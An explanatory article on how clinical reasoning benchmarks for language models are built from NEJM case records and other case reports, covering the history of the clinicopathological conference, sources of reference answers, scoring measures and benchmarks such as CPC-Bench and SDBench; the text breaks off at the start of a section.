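# Clinical reasoning benchmarks built from real case records: how expert consensus sets the correct answers

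## Teaching cases as tests of diagnosis: history and basic terms

A clinical reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of medical questions, with a fixed scoring method, for measuring how well a test-taker can work out what is wrong with a patient and what to do about it. Many of the best-known benchmarks start from case records, which are written accounts of real patients' illnesses that doctors publish for teaching or hospitals keep in their files. Test developers cut off each record before the diagnosis appears and show the test-taker the rest, called the vignette. The test-taker, now usually a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to write new text), replies with a differential diagnosis, which is a list, usually ranked, of the conditions that could explain the patient's findings. A grader then compares the list with the reference answer, which the benchmark counts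 as correct. A benchmark's reference answers together form its answer key.

*Harnessing the open access version of ChatGPT for enhanced clinical opinions* used the procedure in its simplest form. Researchers took 40 case records from the Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) had published in 2022. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 all the text above the heading "Differential Diagnosis", asked it to list possible diagnoses and then pick the most likely one, and checked both replies against the final diagnosis in the journal. The list contained that diagnosis in 17 cases. In 11 of the 17 the model also picked it as the most likely, and in the other six it dropped it when narrowing the list. This scoring assumes that the journal's diagnosis is correct and that a careful reader could have reached it from the text the model was given.

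### Richard Cabot's exercise

The NEJM records come from a teaching exercise several decades older than any diagnostic computer. In 1898 Walter Cannon, a student at Harvard Medical School, found his four-hour lectures "dreary and benumbing", while his roommate at the law school learned from real legal cases. According to Proto (2022), the magazine of Massachusetts General Hospital, Cannon urged the same method on his teachers, and Richard Cabot, an internist at the hospital, took it up. Cabot's first casebook, from 1902, held 43 case summaries, each ending with "Diagnosis? Prognosis? Treatment?", according to the biographical chapter *The Case of Richard Cabot* (1990). A later book, *Case Teaching in Medicine* (1906), was already a test with a separate answer key. A notice of it describes 78 histories with questions and answers, and a students' edition with blank space in place of the answers.

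In 1910 Cabot and the hospital's first full-time pathologist, James Homer Wright, began using the method to teach qualified doctors. Every Thursday at noon, an expert worked through the history of a patient who had died, answered questions from the audience about his reasoning, and committed himself to a diagnosis. The audience then heard the result of the autopsy, which was the only way to be certain at that time. This is the clinicopathological conference (CPC), a teaching exercise in which an expert reasons aloud about a real case before anyone reveals the confirmed diagnosis. Cabot was unusually willing to be wrong in public. When a student asked whether he had considered rheumatic pneumonia, he said he had never thought of it, and the autopsy proved the student right. He had reason to expect such errors, because he had reviewed the autopsy reports of 3,000 cases and published a controversial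 paper in 1912 on the mistakes that doctors habitually made.

Cabot began mailing the cases to some 800 subscribers in 1915. The first of the "Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital" appeared in the *Boston Medical and Surgical Journal*, later the NEJM, in October 1923, according to *A Better Way to Teach Medicine* (2025), a set of panels from the hospital's Russell Museum. Other accounts, including one on the hospital's website, give 1924. More than 7,000 case records have appeared since, and the journal now prints about 40 a year.

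A diagnostic case record has a fixed order. It opens with the presentation of the case, in which the doctors who looked after the patient give the history, the examination and the early test results. The journal prints this part speaker by speaker. In Case 26-2022, an example in *On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, a physician introduces a 48-year-old woman with lesions in the lungs and liver, and a second doctor then describes her chest radiograph. Next, the discussant, an expert who knows only what the presentation contains, goes through the differential diagnosis and ends by naming one condition and the test that would confirm it. The further testing is then reported, usually by the pathologist who read the biopsy or the radiologist who read the decisive scan. The record ends with the final diagnosis. This format is convenient for benchmark builders because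 a heading already marks where to cut the record.

Each such record therefore contains two diagnoses, the discussant's and the confirmed one, and they sometimes differ. In 1978, the NEJM printed a misdiagnosis by Arnold Relman, its editor for many years. Benchmarks use the confirmed diagnosis as the reference answer, so the discussant's diagnosis can serve as a human comparison.

Only some case records can be used to test diagnosis. By 2002 laboratory tests and imaging had become so good that fewer cases were mysteries, and the new editor, Nancy Lee Harris, added cases about treatment, in which the discussant knows the diagnosis from the start. The form on which hospital staff suggest cases, Massachusetts General Hospital's *Proposal for NEJM CPC (Case Records of MGH)*, has separate boxes for cases where the discussant knows the diagnosis and cases where they don't. Anyone building a diagnostic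 test has to separate the two. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) did this by keeping only records with a "Differential Diagnosis" section, which left 143 cases from 2021 to September 2024. In one rare case, the hematologist David Sykes presented a patient with an illness that nobody could name at the time, now called TEMPI syndrome, and readers who had seen similar patients wrote in.

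The conference also had a different aim from the benchmark. Massachusetts General Hospital's *History of the MGH Case Records* quotes Benjamin Castleman, co-editor of a 1960 selection of the cases, as saying that a logical and instructive analysis matters more than the correct diagnosis. Castleman thought that when the true answer is nearly unattainable, a discussant may handle the practical problems well and still get the diagnosis wrong. A test that checks only the final diagnosis would give that discussant no credit. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) make much the same criticism of nearly all earlier evaluations of AI on these cases. That problem was one of their reasons for building CPC-Bench, a benchmark with ten tasks drawn from 7,102 of the conferences.

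### From the lecture theatre to the computer

The use of hard cases to test machines goes back to a paper in *Science* by the computing pioneer Robert Ledley and the radiologist Lee Lusted. *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* (Ledley and Lusted, 1959) set out to describe in formal terms how physicians reason. Symbolic logic narrows the field to the diseases compatible with the findings, probability ranks those that remain, and value theory (the mathematics of choosing between uncertain outcomes) helps to pick a treatment. A computer can attempt diagnosis once it is written as a calculation, but it then needs cases to be tested on. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, credit Ledley and Lusted with arguing for complex cases as the standard, and say that the standard has held ever since. The NEJM conferences became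 the favourite source of test cases. Developers tried simple Bayesian programs on them, then systems built from hand-written rules, then symptom checkers that accept ordinary language, and now language models.

*Clinical Case Discussions*, which describes a course in which medical students teach each other, says published case records work well in the classroom because they are real, are complex enough to support a broad differential, contain enough data to disclose step by step, and include an experienced clinician's reasoning. These qualities also make them suitable for tests, but a model may have read the published answers during its training. At least one older set of cases avoids this problem. Six vignettes from a landmark study of diagnostic computer systems have been kept unpublished so that nobody could memorize them, and researchers still use them.

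Teaching cases now come from other sources besides the conferences. NEJM Healer is a collection of virtual patients for assessing clinical reasoning. In the version that Brodeur and colleagues used, each of 20 patients is presented in four stages: the first presentation at triage, the questions about symptoms, the physical examination and the tests. The NEJM's Image Challenges show a picture, sometimes with no text beyond "What is the diagnosis?". The journal also runs an online quiz, Case Challenge, in which readers choose among six possible diagnoses for a forthcoming case record. Many other medical journals have copied the case record format, and their case reports are another source.

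Case records differ from licensing-exam questions, even when the two look alike on the page. The writer of an exam question usually starts with the point to be tested, invents a patient to fit it, includes the details a candidate needs, and offers a few options, one of which is designed to be the best. A case record starts with a real patient. Some of the findings are misleading, there is no list of options, and the correct diagnosis may be a disease that most doctors never see.

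Raw hospital records lie at the other extreme. For one experiment, Brodeur and colleagues took 76 cases from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and used what the record contained at triage, after the emergency physician's assessment and on admission. Nobody had tidied the notes or selected details for teaching. Teaching cases fall between exam questions and raw records. They describe real people, but an editor has chosen each one for its teaching value, and Buckley and colleagues call them "highly curated and information dense".

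### Where the reference answer comes from

Benchmarks made from cases get their reference answers in three ways, and most disputes about a score depend on which one the builders used.

The simplest way to set the correct answer is to copy the diagnosis documented in the case. If the pathologist recorded a particular tumour, for example, the test-taker is marked on whether they list it. The reference diagnosis is then meant to be what the patient actually had, whatever the doctors at the time believed. Most tests built on the NEJM conferences use this method, including SDBench, where the test-taker has to ask for each finding before committing to a diagnosis.

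Many clinical questions have no such fact to settle them, such as which drug to start tonight or whether to send a frail patient for surgery. For these matters of judgement, benchmark builders convene an expert panel, a group of clinicians who agree on the answer. For example, 25 physician experts used consensus methods to develop the five Grey Matters vignettes and their scoring. The vignettes, which Brodeur and colleagues also used, are based on real cases and ask about the next steps in management. Physicians working with their usual resources got a median of 34% of the points. They may have overlooked a good deal, or the panel's scoring list may have contained many things that a competent doctor would do without writing down. Readers cannot tell which from the score alone, a problem that hardly arises when a tumour has been identified under a microscope.

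The last option is to score against all of the panel's answers, even when its members disagree. A script concordance test does this by giving credit for each answer in proportion to the number of panel members who chose it. If six of ten experts think a new finding makes a diagnosis more likely and three think it changes nothing, a test-taker who agrees with the six earns full credit and one who agrees with the three earns half.

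One patient can supply questions with all three kinds of answer key. Suppose a woman comes in with chest pain and a scan later shows a clot in the lung. The scan provides the answer to "What does she have?" The answer to "Should she have had a blood thinner before the scan?" has to come from a panel that can agree. Good doctors may differ on "How much should her normal heart tracing have lowered your suspicion?", in which case the most accurate key available is the spread of their answers. Each kind of key has a different weakness. A documented diagnosis is wrong if somebody misread the scan, and an agreed answer is wrong if the panel shares a bad habit. A spread of answers depends on which experts were chosen, even if none of them made a mistake.

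Some questions belong to more than one category. When Brodeur and colleagues asked a model which test to order next, they compared its answer with what the patient's doctors had actually done. The record shows what the doctors chose, but not whether it was the best choice. The two physician graders could therefore give a middle score to a plan that differed from the real one but would still have helped.

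### Four measures

Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis is among the first *k* diagnoses listed. Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*, gave 75 consecutive Massachusetts General case records to GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. Its top-1 accuracy was 22% and its top-3 accuracy was 42%. The right diagnosis appeared somewhere in its list 68% of the time, but that figure has no fixed *k*, and a longer list has more chances to include the right diagnosis. List length was clearly not the only factor, though, because the older GPT-3.5 produced about twice as many different diagnoses and included the right one only 48% of the time. Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues also cite another study of GPT-4 on cases from the same series, in which the right diagnosis appeared somewhere in the list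 64% of the time, close to their own figure, but came first 39% of the time. Top-1 accuracy can apparently differ a good deal between studies of the same model.

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a program answers yes-or-no questions. For example, a program might have to say whether each of 200 patients with chest pain has a clot in the lung, when 20 of them do. If it flags 18 of those 20, its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom it correctly flags, is 90%. If it clears 144 of the 180 patients without a clot, its specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly clears, is 80%. The other 36 are false alarms, so only a third of the 54 patients it flagged have a clot. A program that flagged everyone would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

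Top-k accuracy on case records is similar to sensitivity without specificity to balance it. Every patient in the set has a disease to find, and a list that includes the right diagnosis loses no points for the wrong ones. A test-taker can therefore score high despite many false alarms. Researchers also use sensitivity and specificity to check graders. If physicians accept 50 of a model's answers and an automatic grader accepts 45 of those 50, the grader's sensitivity is 90%.

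Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two physicians each mark the same 100 answers right or wrong, and they agree on 80. If each marked 50 right and 50 wrong, random marks in those proportions would agree on about 50 answers, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Now suppose each marked 90 right and 10 wrong, and they still agree on 80 but never mark the same answer wrong. Random marks in those proportions would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa drops to about −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

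In a study by Brodeur and colleagues, two physicians scored the differential diagnoses that OpenAI's o1-preview had written for the 143 NEJM cases and agreed on 120 (84%), with a kappa of 0.66. When they scored the model's choice of next test, they agreed slightly more often, on 113 of 130 (87%), but kappa was only 0.26. Nearly nine in ten of the test plans had earned the top mark, so the agreement expected by chance was already very high. (Both kappas are weighted to count a near miss on a graded scale as partial agreement, so the formula above won't reproduce them exactly.) A low kappa with a high percentage may mean that the raters disagreed about the few answers that were not obviously good, or just that there were too few of those answers to tell.

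## Turning a case record into test questions

Benchmark developers have to decide which case records to use, where to stop the text, what to delete before that point, and what kind of answer to ask for. These decisions can matter as much as the choice of model. On CPC-Bench, which Buckley and colleagues built from the Massachusetts General Hospital conferences, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 listed the right diagnosis for either 27% or 84% of the same 377 cases, depending on how much of each case it was given.

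### Choosing the cases

For CPC-Bench, Buckley and colleagues collected all 7,102 conferences published between October 1923 and February 2025. They used a model that reads page images to convert those from before 1945 to text, since nobody had digitized them. For the diagnostic tasks, the team took only the 409 conferences published since January 2015 and kept the 377 that have a section headed "Differential Diagnosis", the same filter that Brodeur and colleagues used.

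In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built SDBench, an interactive benchmark from Microsoft, using 304 consecutive cases from 2017 to 2025 in the same series. Using consecutive cases prevented them from picking ones that suited their own system, although the journal's editors had already picked the cases for difficulty.

A few hundred cases give only a rough estimate of a model's accuracy. If a model gets about half of 377 cases right, the 95% confidence interval extends about five percentage points either side of its score. With 75 cases, as in Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues' study, it extends about eleven. To get more cases, benchmark builders have turned to ordinary medical journals, which publish case reports by the thousand, often free to reuse. *CUPCase* (Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,562 reports that the *Journal of Medical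 Case Reports* published between 2012 and 2020, which brings the margin below two points. *Benchmarking LLMs on Authentic Cases from Medical Journals* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ClinBench, which has more than 2,000 questions in 11 specialties and a separate track for rare diseases.

A large benchmark can still draw most of its cases from one specialty. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) introduces ClinMM-Bench, which has 1,089 cases and 3,760 images from open-access reports in eight specialties. Radiology supplies 679 of the cases, while internal medicine and emergency medicine supply 23 each, so the overall score mostly reflects performance on radiology cases.

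### Taking the answer out of the text

The conferences are easy to split into a question and an answer. In most of the diagnostic tasks in CPC-Bench, the test-taker gets the full "Presentation of Case" section and nothing after it. The reference diagnosis comes from the last section that contains the word "diagnosis".

Ordinary case reports have no standard point at which to cut the text to hide the diagnosis. They are written after the diagnosis is known, so it may appear in the second sentence or be given away by a treatment that makes sense for only one disease. Perets and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove the diagnosis and everything that happened after it from each report, and to return the diagnosis separately. They adjusted their instructions on a sample of 35 reports, processed the whole set and checked another 35 by hand. Five of those still named the diagnosis,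 so they ran the model again, this time telling it which diagnosis to look for. In a further sample of 35, no report named the diagnosis.

That last check can't rule out that nearly 300 questions still contain their own answers. If 8% of the reports did, a random sample of 35 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The check also covered only explicit mentions. Liu and colleagues put ClinBench through a review involving medical experts, who are better placed to notice a treatment or test order that reveals the disease.

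Hospital files need a different kind of cleaning, because doctors record their suspicions during care. PhysioNet, an online archive of medical research data, holds a dataset of records from 2,400 patients, most of them with appendicitis or an inflamed gallbladder. The dataset's builders kept only the findings section of each radiology report, since the radiologist's conclusion would have made the task trivial. They replaced any remaining mention of the disease with a blank. The underlying records use the same blank for removed identifying details, so it shouldn't reveal where the diagnosis was.

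The conference presentations keep the radiologist's description of the scan. This is fair to the discussant, who hears it too, but it means a radiologist has already done much of the image interpretation, so a text-only test is weak evidence of how well a model reads images. Buckley and colleagues also gave models the images and tables without any narrative, using the 356 cases that have at least one figure or table. o3 put the right diagnosis first in 19% of cases and in its top ten in 40%, compared with 60% and 84% when it had the text. The difference doesn't isolate the effect of image reading, because removing the narrative also removes the patient's history.

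### Marking up the cases, and the value of normal findings

Searching a case record for the name of the disease misses some hints about the diagnosis. For example, "There was no lymphadenopathy" reports a normal finding, but it also shows that somebody felt for swollen lymph nodes, perhaps because they were considering lymphoma. A patient would never volunteer this finding, so in a real consultation the doctor has to think of checking for it. The reader of a case record gets the result without having to think of the check.

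To measure the value of such phrases, Buckley and colleagues first had to find them all. Ten physicians, five fully qualified internists and five still in training, each marked up 20 cases. Two physicians marked up every case, giving 200 sets of markings for 100 cases and allowing the team to compare them. The physicians labelled individual words as events in the disease, investigations or management. For investigations, they also recorded whether the result was abnormal or, as with the lymph nodes, explicitly not abnormal. The team then used these labels to develop and check an automatic method based on o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and ran it on all the other cases.

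The physicians covered every diagnostic case from January 2023 to February 2025, plus an even sample going back to 1991. There are about 40 conferences a year, so recent cases must have made up most of the hundred cases they covered. The automatic labels for older cases are therefore based on rather few examples from the same period. This matters little for the diagnostic tasks, which use cases from 2015 onward.

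Once the findings were labeled, the team deleted the normal ones and asked for the diagnosis again. Top-1 accuracy dropped by around 4 to 5% on average across models in the first version of the paper, and by 2 to 3% in the revised version. Both drops are small, so the abnormal findings apparently carry most of the information in these cases. This does not justify the same conclusion about a clinic, where much of the work is ruling things out.

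### Ten tasks from one archive

The same material can support very different questions. CPC-Bench has ten tasks:

| Task | What the test-taker gets | What it has to produce | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | Full text of the presentation | Ranked list of ten diagnoses | 377 cases |
| Testing plan | Full text of the presentation | The next test or management step | 377 cases |
| Diagnostic touchpoints | The presentation in up to five instalments | Ranked list of ten diagnoses after each | 377 cases |
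| Information omission | The presentation without normal findings | Ranked list of ten diagnoses | 377 cases |
| Clinical reasoning | Full text of the presentation | Ten diagnoses, with evidence for and against each | 377 cases |
| Visual differential diagnosis | Images and tables only | Ranked list of ten diagnoses | 356 cases |
| Question answering | A question about the presentation and five options | One letter | About 1,900 questions |
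| Visual question answering | An image, a question and five options | One letter | About 1,900 questions |
| Image Challenge | An image, a question and five options, usually with a vignette | One letter | 1,021 questions |
| Literature search | The text around a missing citation | Ranked list of ten citations | Claims from 937 cases |

Buckley and colleagues keep these full sets private for a leaderboard and planned a smaller public version, with 100 diagnostic cases for most tasks. In their 2025 results, o3 had the highest top-10 accuracy on differential diagnosis, at 84%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 78%, Anthropic's Claude 4.0 Sonnet 69%, and Meta's open model Llama-3.1-405B 58%. Newer models have since replaced all four.

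The scoring rule for the testing plan task doesn't penalize extra tests. A plan earns two points if it includes the tests the patient's doctors ordered, with or without others, one point if it differs but would have helped, and none if it would have been useless. A plan that included every available test would therefore get full marks. o3 chose an appropriate next test in 98% of cases, but that figure doesn't reflect whether it also ordered many tests the patient didn't need.

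The clinical reasoning task comes closest to what the conferences were for. A program breaks the discussant's published argument into triples, each consisting of a diagnosis, a piece of evidence, and whether the evidence counts for or against that diagnosis. It does the same with the model's answer, and another model counts the matches:

recall = matching triples / triples in the discussant's argument

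precision = matching triples / triples in the model's argument

Suppose the discussant's section yields 30 triples, the model produces 40, and 20 match. Recall is 67% and precision is 50%. The model's other 20 triples may be wrong, or they may be sound points that the discussant had no room for, but they lower precision equally either way. The answer key here is one expert's essay, written for an audience, which is a much narrower standard than a diagnosis made under the microscope.

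Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to grade, since a program only has to compare letters, but they need wrong options. For the two question-answering tasks in CPC-Bench, a model wrote the questions and two physicians checked a sample. For CUPCase, Perets and colleagues converted each diagnosis into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and did the same for the descriptions of 94,766 diagnostic codes that American hospitals use. They assumed that the closest code would be the diagnosis itself and used the next three as wrong options.

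The resulting alternatives can be odd. For Gorlin syndrome, an inherited condition that causes skin cancers, they were "Kearns-Sayre syndrome, right eye", "Goniosynechiae, right eye" and "Hurler-Scheie syndrome". These resemble the right answer more in name than as illnesses, and a doctor trying to write a hard question would be unlikely to choose them. The options also differ in wording, because a physician wrote the correct one and the others came from a coding manual.

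Unsurprisingly, the multiple-choice scores are close together. GPT-4o, the best model Perets and colleagues tested, got 87.9%, and the much smaller Llama3-8B got 80.1%. When the same models had to write out a diagnosis, the gap grew from 8 points to 26. The free-text answers were scored with BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, so differences in medical knowledge may not explain the whole gap. Llama3.1-8B, a later version of the small model, scored only one point higher than Llama3-8B on multiple choice but 16 points higher in free text, which may have as much to do with how it phrased its answers as with what it knew.

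### Revealing a case in stages

Vignettes normally present a case all at once, but a patient's illness unfolds over time, and several benchmarks try to restore that sequence. For CPC-Bench, physicians divided each presentation into events, which are passages that describe the patient in one place at one time, such as at home six months earlier or on admission to hospital. The average case has about eight events. In the touchpoints task, the test-taker reads them in up to five instalments and gives a new list of diagnoses after each instalment.

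After the first event, o3 included the reference diagnosis in its list in 27% of cases and GPT-4o in 24%, a difference well within the margin of error. By the fifth event, o3 had gained 28 percentage points (29 in the first version of the paper) and GPT-4o had gained 15, so o3's advantage came almost entirely from how it used later findings. Its score of about 55% was still far below the 84% it reached with the complete presentation, presumably because the fifth event often comes before some of the most useful test results.

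The 27% hit rate looks high for a first event that may be little more than a few months of tiredness and weight loss, but the answers are scored with hindsight. At that stage a sensible doctor lists conditions that are common or dangerous to miss, and the disease that finally appears in the NEJM is often neither. A test-taker that recognizes this kind of case can list rare diseases from the start, which is likely to raise its score but would be a poor approach with ordinary patients.

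Models score lower when graders judge the whole list of possible diagnoses. An April 2026 study gave 21 models 29 published cases in stages, beginning with age, sex and symptoms and adding the examination and laboratory results later. Medical students scored the answers at each stage. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning*, the models were good at the final diagnosis, but all of them failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* reports that the study covered 16,254 responses and that the models were less accurate at differential diagnosis than at choosing tests. A benchmark that only checks for the final diagnosis would miss most of this weakness, because a poor list can still contain the correct diagnosis.

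The CUPCase results seem to suggest the opposite. Perets and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the first fifth of each report, and it kept 87% of its multiple-choice score and 89% of its free-text score. They took this as a good sign for early diagnosis. The multiple-choice result, 76.8%, is partly due to the four-option format, since guessing alone would score 25% and the right answer is always among the options.

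The free-text result is even weaker evidence. GPT-4o's BERTScore fell from 76.4 with the full report to 67.7 with a fifth of it. Perets and colleagues also scored their own wrong options against the correct diagnoses, and those averaged between 68 and 69.5. By this measure, GPT-4o's answers from a fifth of the text were on average no closer to the correct diagnoses than options chosen to be wrong. Because wrong answers score so high, GPT-4o could keep "89% of its performance" and still have lost nearly all of its ability to identify the diagnosis.

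ClinMM-Bench also presents each case in stages, averaging 5.45 rounds, and reveals images along with the text. It supplies a reference account of the reasoning as well as a final diagnosis. In all these staged tests, however, test-takers receive the next finding whether or not they would have asked for it. For example, if the patient's doctor made the unusual decision to test for a rare antibody, every test-taker gets the result.

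### Letting the test-taker ask

SDBench removes this help. The test-taker starts with an abstract of two or three sentences, for example about a 52-year-old man in Argentina with fever, respiratory failure and shadows on his lung scan. It can then ask a question, order a test or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case. A second model, the gatekeeper, answers using the full case record.

Physicians wrote the gatekeeper's rules. It may report findings but not interpret them. It turns down vague requests, so the test-taker has to order a complete blood count rather than "blood work". It withholds scans until the test-taker orders them, and it reveals a finding that would settle the diagnosis by itself only in response to the exact test that produces it. Nori and colleagues also charged $300 for a visit, which covers any number of questions up to the next test order, and priced the tests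 from the 2023 list of a large American health system. These charges make it expensive to order every test, a strategy the CPC-Bench testing task would reward.

The paper shows what this adds with the case of a patient who drank hand sanitizer on the ward while in hospital for alcohol withdrawal. o3, working alone, settled early on a toxic reaction to antibiotics. It ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. Nori and colleagues then ran the case with their own system, MAI-DxO, which makes one model play a panel of five doctors with different jobs, such as keeping the list of hypotheses or arguing against the leading one. In the first round, the panel identified a possible exposure in the hospital from the timing. It asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. A test for toxic alcohols then showed raised acetone,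 and the panel reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

An ordinary vignette would either include the patient's admission of drinking hand sanitizer on the ward, which makes the case easy, or leave it out, which might make the case impossible. In this simulation, the score depends on thinking to ask about it. The simulation is easier than real practice in one respect, because the gatekeeper answered truthfully the first time, while a real patient might well deny it.

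The hardest problem in building SDBench was handling tests that the real doctors never ordered. In early trials, physicians and models often asked for details missing from the published case, and the gatekeeper at first replied "Not Available". Because the record contains the tests that led the real doctors to the answer, whether a result was available hinted at whether the test-taker was on the right track. The reply also discouraged people from taking a different but reasonable route. Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper invent a realistic result that fits the rest of the case, without marking it as invented.

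A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, both real and invented. They looked for clues to the diagnosis, results of tests nobody had ordered, interpretations, and decisive findings released too early. They flagged eight, but agreed after discussion that none had leaked the diagnosis. This is good evidence that the gatekeeper does not give away the diagnosis, but weaker evidence that the invented results match what the patient's tests would have shown.

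A transcript in the paper, with the invented replies marked, suggests why that matters. The patient is a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and thickened tissue around her heart, vessels and kidneys. MAI-DxO first proposed IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that causes fibrous swellings, and ordered the blood test for it. The gatekeeper invented a normal result, and MAI-DxO then ranked that diagnosis third. It turned to Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in the tissues, and ordered a biopsy, leg X-rays and a genetic test. The genetic result came from the record, but the gatekeeper invented the biopsy report and X-ray results, both of which closely fitted Erdheim-Chester disease. MAI-DxO's final answer, Erdheim-Chester disease, was correct.

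The gatekeeper needs access to the final diagnosis to keep invented test results consistent with it, so those results tend to support that diagnosis. Real results do so less reliably, because a biopsy needle can miss the diseased tissue and an early X-ray can look normal. Inventing results removes the clue that an answer of "Not Available" would give, but the invented results may point to the diagnosis more clearly than real ones would. Nobody can tell from the overall scores how often this determines whether a case is diagnosed correctly.

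*Science* published the study on October 22, 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The code is now public, and Nori, Daswani and colleagues' project page, *SDBench*, lists two more sets of cases, one drawn from de-identified hospital records and one made up of five invented cases for trying out the software. The NEJM cases still require a licence from the journal.

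In the 2025 version, o3 without the panel solved 78.6% of the cases at an average cost of $7,850, while GPT-4o solved 49.3% for $2,745 and physicians solved about 20%. In CPC-Bench, o3 put the right diagnosis first in only 60% of cases, even though it read the whole presentation there and started SDBench with just a three-sentence abstract. The two benchmarks use different graders and share only some of their cases, but the main reason for the gap is probably that CPC-Bench cuts the record before the decisive test, whereas in SDBench the model can order the biopsy and read the result before naming the disease.

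## What stands behind the diagnosis printed in a case record

The diagnosis at the end of a case record may rest on anything from a full autopsy to one doctor's opinion. Benchmarks give the same credit for matching it regardless of the evidence behind it, so what a score means depends partly on how good that evidence was.

### Grades of proof

An autopsy is the strongest evidence, because the pathologist can examine every organ, including those that nobody suspected. It fails to establish a cause of death in fewer than 5% of adults, according to *The Persistent Value of the Autopsy*. The meta-analysis *Discrepancies between clinical and autopsy diagnosis and the value of post mortem* (2005) found that over 20% of unexpected autopsy findings, including 5% of the major ones, can be correctly diagnosed only by examining tissue under a microscope. But a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm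 may leave no trace. A heart attack can also kill a patient before the muscle visibly changes, which takes at least an hour, according to *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis and post-mortem findings in intensive care unit* (Rusu, Lavis and colleagues, 2021).

In a biopsy, a pathologist examines a living patient's tissue under a microscope, but the sample may be only a few millimetres long. A finding of cancer is usually close to conclusive. A normal result is much weaker evidence because the needle may have missed the diseased tissue, and some abnormal patterns fit more than one disease. Granulomas, which are small clumps of immune cells, occur in both tuberculosis and sarcoidosis. A culture, in which the laboratory grows an organism from a sample, identifies the organism but doesn't prove that it made the patient ill. Bacteria from spinal fluid are strong evidence of meningitis,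 while a common skin bacterium in one blood bottle out of four is probably contamination.

A genetic test may not settle a diagnosis. Undiagnosed patients often carry dozens to hundreds of rare variants that appear harmful, but typically only one or two cause the disease (Cooperstein, Ward and colleagues, 2026, *Phenotype-first patient matching with SimPheny identifies diagnostic candidates beyond curated gene associations*). Someone still has to judge whether the gene explains the symptoms. The Undiagnosed Diseases Network (UDN), an American research programme for patients whose doctors have not found a diagnosis, grades its diagnoses as certain, highly likely, tentative or low, and counts patients in the last two grades as undiagnosed.

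Recovery on treatment is even weaker evidence, because many patients would have recovered anyway and steroids improve many unrelated illnesses. Without any of these, a diagnosis rests on clinical judgement alone, as most do in ordinary practice. AHRQ PSNet's *autopsy revelation*, a commentary on a US government patient-safety site, notes that most patients never get a definitive check of the working diagnosis. An answer key normally lists only the name of the disease, so a user of the benchmark can't tell whether a diagnosis was made from tissue or only seemed the best fit.

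### How often autopsies contradict the doctors

Autopsy studies give some idea of how many unchecked diagnoses are wrong. Researchers compare the doctors' diagnosis at the time of death with the pathologist's findings, and sort the results into classes devised by the physician Lee Goldman. Class I is a major missed diagnosis that would have changed treatment and might have saved or prolonged the patient's life. Class II is a major missed diagnosis that probably would not have changed care. Classes III and IV are minor missed diagnoses, and class V is complete agreement.

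Rusu and colleagues compared clinical diagnoses with autopsy findings at a Brussels university hospital where doctors request an autopsy for every intensive care death unless the family objects. Between 2016 and 2018, 888 patients died in intensive care and pathologists examined 473 of them, an unusually high share. An intensive care doctor made the comparison in the 437 cases that met the study's criteria. The pathologists found a cause of death in all but one. There was a major discrepancy in 44 cases (10.1%), including ten with a class I discrepancy (2.3% of all cases). Clots in the lung were the most common class I finding.

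Rates are higher elsewhere. Marcoen, Blot and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical vs. autopsy diagnostic discrepancies in the intensive care unit*, pooled 42 studies with 6,305 autopsies and estimated rates of 19.3% for major missed diagnoses and 6.5% for class I. Surprisingly, given how much scanning has improved, the class I rate had not changed over time. A South African series, *Major discrepancy between clinical and autopsy diagnosis* (2026), found major discrepancies in 51 of 267 records (about 19%), and 88% of these were class I, compared with under a quarter in Brussels. Differences in access to tests and treatment may explain part of this gap, but the classes also depend on someone's judgment of what earlier treatment would have achieved.

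Doctors often object that autopsies overstate the error rate because only puzzling patients get one. This is partly right. Marcoen and colleagues found fewer discrepancies where hospitals did more autopsies, and the Brussels rate is about half the pooled one. But selection can't fully explain the error rate, because clinicians have only a modest ability to predict which autopsies will reveal something important. For intensive care deaths at a well-equipped hospital, the true rate is probably closer to one in ten than one in five.

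Neither figure is an error rate for the NEJM cases. A missed diagnosis is often an additional one that leaves the main diagnosis correct, such as an unnoticed clot in the lung of a patient with leukaemia. Conference patients have also usually been investigated at length, and in Brussels major discrepancies were less common after longer stays (4.5% among patients who had spent at least ten days in hospital, 13.8% among the rest). The autopsy evidence matters more for answer keys that come from ordinary hospital files, such as those for the Boston emergency department cases, where there may be no tissue to check the diagnosis against.

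### Getting one answer out of the record

CPC-Bench's rule of taking the last section marked "diagnosis" finds the right text in the modern conferences, but it doesn't specify how much of that text a test-taker has to match.

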